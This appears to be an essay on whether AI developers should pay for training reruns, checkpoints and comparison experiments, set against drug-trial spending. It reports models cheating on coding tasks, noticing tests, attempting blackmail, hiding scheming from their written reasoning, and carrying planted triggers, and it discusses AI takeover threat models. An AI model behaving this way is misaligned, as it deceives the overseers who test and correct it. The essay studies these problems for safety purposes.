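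The evidence is more mixed than this suggests. A reader commenting on Garriga-Alonso's essay cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved fairly often in situations far from its training. A cheap repair that removes a fault from the test may leave it elsewhere, so the developer needs to know how the repair generalises, which is a question about the training method.

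### The case that the pattern recurs

Developers can patch a fault only if they can see it. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned and that the faults so far have been easy to detect. Misbehaving models have written down their reasons, and testers could stage scenarios that brought out the behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he expects some later models to hide their faults better. He worries most about long training on tasks such as running a business, which could reward a model for gathering money and influence.

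If testers could no longer tell whether training had worked, developers would have to get it right the first time. Hubinger suspects that their best evidence would then come from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they know what a good test should find or a good remedy should fix. Researchers would try a training method on these models to predict how it would affect the real one. Developers would need to understand the method before training the real model, because testing the finished model would come too late.

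Leike is more hopeful but expects the same difficulty. He writes that once people cannot follow what a model is doing, improving its alignment will be like raising a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. As an example of how knowledge of the method can help, he describes how Anthropic found that one dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested. Anthropic removed the dataset, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

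But such knowledge costs more to produce as models grow. Baines and colleagues, whose largest model had 110 billion weights, wrote that the time and computing needed for more midtraining runs made it impractical to add seeds. Their runs did not even repeat pretraining. Researchers can usually afford enough runs only on models much weaker than the ones that worry them.

Karnofsky calls a version of this the "lab mice problem" on his blog, Cold Takes. When he wrote, hardly any AI systems deceived or manipulated their supervisors, so researchers who wanted to study such behaviour were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. That difficulty has eased, as he expected, because models now cheat, attempt blackmail and notice when they are being tested. But the next model always differs somewhat from the ones researchers have studied. Karnofsky also assumes that each stage of drug testing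 predicts the next reasonably well. This overrates animal studies, because finding no harm in animals barely changes the estimated risk to people.

Drug researchers can move from mice to people gradually, starting with a few volunteers and a small dose, and AI developers can similarly release a model to a few users first. But for an AI capable of overpowering humanity, it is hard to say what kind of limited release would be equivalent to a small dose.

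In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have to align an AI before it is capable of killing everyone, and that the alignment has to hold afterwards, in conditions they could never safely test. Suppose you tested whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by giving him mock powers over a town and seeing if he abused them. The townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

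Testers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to seize power, to see what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI fooled by this would be less capable than one that could actually seize power. Reading the AI's thoughts would not be enough either, because someone would still have to predict how those thoughts would change as it became more capable. The same objection applies to retraining. Fifty reruns of a weaker model would show precisely how the method works on that model, but not whether it would work on a more capable one.

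How much this matters depends partly on how abruptly AI systems change. Leike expects fairly continuous progress toward AI systems that do alignment research, which would let developers adapt their safeguards at each step. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept gradual progress and still say that an AI's first real opportunity to take over is unlike every earlier situation. No experiment run beforehand could prove them wrong. This is a reason for caution about building such systems, but it does little to help a developer decide which experiments to run in the meantime.

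Cheap tests and patches might also fall behind for a less drastic reason. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. A fault rate that was tolerable in a chatbot may be unacceptable in an agent that runs a company's computers.

### What the safety budgets show

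Schons estimates that drug companies devote 50 to 90% of development spending to safety and quality, whereas AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage on assurance. He criticizes AI companies for this, calling it an inversion of what mature industries do.

The drug figure depends on a broad definition. Schons divides the cost of a $1 billion drug roughly as follows.

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
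|---|---|
| Failed candidates | 330 |
| Preclinical work | 225 |
| Clinical trials | 335 |
| Process development and manufacturing | 100, of which about 66 for quality |

Clinical trials and manufacturing quality together make up only about 40% of drug companies' spending. The share passes half if preclinical work counts as safety spending, and reaches about 96% if failed candidates count too. But not all of this money goes to safety, because many candidates fail because they don't work, and the trials of successful drugs also measure whether they work. It is more accurate to say that drug companies spend 50 to 90% of their money finding out whether a drug is fit to sell.

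The AI figure covers less. It rests on Schons's estimate that training accounts for more than 95% of a model's cost, and on what unnamed people in the industry told him. It seems to leave out the tests and experiments that show whether a model is any good, which are AI's closest equivalent to efficacy trials. Final training runs use only a small part of research computing, and a good part of the rest goes to experiments. Comparing like with like would narrow the gap, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

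A low share might also just mean that testing is cheap. Two percent of a $250 million run is $5 million, which would pay for about 2.7 million attempts at the agent leaderboard's average cost but only 94 patients in a phase 3 trial. If the AI industry matched the drug industry's percentage, it would mostly be paying for more attempts than anyone could use. Regulators would do better to ask for a certain strength of evidence, such as an upper limit on the rate of some harm, and let that requirement determine how much developers spend.

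This defence covers only the knowledge that cheap tests can supply. Schons suggests that developers spend at least a tenth as much on assurance as on training. In the example, that would raise assurance spending fivefold to $25 million, which is still less than the $30 million needed to repeat post-training once. A larger safety budget could make more difference if part of it went to comparison runs, but even a much larger one would pay for only a few.

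### Learning from a run already paid for

Drug companies pay for comparisons because American law requires them to prove that a drug is safe and effective, normally with controlled trials. A control group costs money and contributes to sales only through the evidence it provides.

AI developers face no such general requirement. They pay for a frontier run because they expect a more capable model, and a second model that differs in one ingredient would give them little more to sell. The costly stage in AI usually produces much less knowledge of the training method than it could, because nobody trains the comparison model.

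On the other hand, the training run will happen anyway, so the relevant cost of learning from it is only the extra spending, and some ways of learning add very little. If a developer keeps 100 checkpoints of 5 terabytes each, at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage costs $120,000 a year, or about 0.05% of the cost of the run.

Those checkpoints may hold evidence that the finished model does not. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and later stop showing them, because it has learned to leave them out of its written reasoning or to phrase them innocently. They also cite a study that tracked how often OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% early in one stage of reinforcement learning to more than 20% later on. Someone with only the final model could not see that rise or look for the training tasks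 that caused it.

Checkpoints can also make repairs easier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment typically appears late in fine-tuning, after a model has learned at least three-quarters of the narrow task. With two large open models, going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the misalignment completely in five of seven cases. The researchers had no intermediate checkpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they slowed its training instead, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

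A comparison branch costs more. A developer could train a second model from the end of pretraining, without a suspected set of midtraining documents, for about $50 million, a fifth of the price of the main run. A brief branch that changed the data for only 1% of pretraining would cost about $2 million, though it might be too short to show the effect. If the developer has kept the right checkpoint, it can wait until a problem appears before deciding whether to run a comparison. Without that checkpoint, the $50 million comparison would cost $250 million.

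Researchers can sometimes make the comparison within a single training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten experiments while training one model with 1.5 billion weights, changing 1.8% of its training text in total. In one experiment they planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. In another they added texts about invented people and places to see how many times a fact must appear in the training text before a model learns it. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that researchers had run separately, and all five broadly matched the earlier results.

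Experiments in the same training run could interfere with one another. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a checkpoint on the data for one experiment and measured the outcomes of all the others. They repeated this for each experiment and found no significant interference, although the check was unsuitable for one of the ten. The experiments also hardly harmed the model, which answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

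If the same held at frontier scale, a developer could add ten experiments to a $250 million run for little more than the staff time. However, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested models with at most 2.7 billion weights, and they recommend the method for outcomes that respond to small changes in the data. It works because a model can learn one invented fact without learning another. Questions about a model's overall character still need separate models, because the same model cannot be generally honest for one experiment and generally dishonest for another.

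### When is a rerun worth its price?

A rerun is worth buying when

chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the rerun

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that one ingredient of midtraining makes its models dangerous. If the ingredient is harmful and the developer uses it in its next model, it will lose $5 billion. Leaving the ingredient out makes the model less capable and costs $600 million in sales. Without more evidence, the expected loss from using it is $500 million, which is less than $600 million, so the developer uses it.

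An experiment that always gave the right answer would change this decision 10% of the time. When it did, the developer would give up $600 million to avoid losing $5 billion, a gain of $4.4 billion. That makes the experiment worth 0.1 × $4.4 billion, or $440 million. Six runs that start from the end of pretraining are worth buying because they cost $300 million, but six runs from random weights cost $1.5 billion, which is more than the experiment is worth.

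A drug company can rely on a trial for as long as it sells the same molecule, while every new AI model needs new tests. A finding about a training ingredient might outlast the model it was tested on, and if it settled the question for two models, the experiment could be worth up to twice as much. But methods also change, and OpenAI's midtraining result suggests that later training can erase an effect.

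Real experiments also give wrong answers. Let *s* be the chance of detecting a harmful ingredient and *f* the chance of a false alarm about a harmless one. In millions of dollars, the value of the experiment is

0.1 × *s* × 4,400 − 0.9 × *f* × 600 = 440*s* − 540*f*

The second term is the loss from dropping harmless ingredients. Variation between seeds lowers *s* and raises *f*. Suppose a harmful ingredient raises the rate of misbehaviour by 10 percentage points. The developer trains three models with the ingredient and three without, and drops it if the average rates differ by more than 5 points.

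| Standard deviation between seeds | Chance of the right answer | Value of the experiment | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 99.9% | $439 million | Yes |
| 5 points | 89% | $332 million | Yes, barely |
| 10 points | 73% | $175 million | No |

More runs do not rescue the last case. Twelve would raise the value to about $251 million and the cost to $600 million.

Low predictive validity similarly reduces the value of experiments on small models, and running more seeds does not fix the problem. Suppose a $5 million experiment on small models matches the full-scale result 70% of the time, whether or not the ingredient is harmful. It is worth $146 million, which is a third of the value of a perfect experiment but still well worth the money. Its value falls to $48 million at 60% and to nothing at 55%, because at that point even a finding of harm would not justify giving up the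 sales.

A developer can also use the small experiment to decide whether to buy the large one. If the large experiment is right 89% of the time and the two go wrong independently, the large one is worth $324 million after an alarm from the small models, slightly more than its price, but only $115 million after a clean result. Running the small experiment first, and the large one only after an alarm, gains the developer about $149 million on average, compared with $32 million for going straight to the large one.

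This assumes that the developer would bear the whole $5 billion loss. If four-fifths of it fell on other people, the developer would save only $1 billion by dropping a harmful ingredient and would give up $600 million in sales. Even a perfect experiment would then be worth just $40 million to the developer, though it would be worth $440 million to everyone combined. A company in that position would not buy the $300 million experiment unless someone required it to, as the law requires drug companies to pay for trials.
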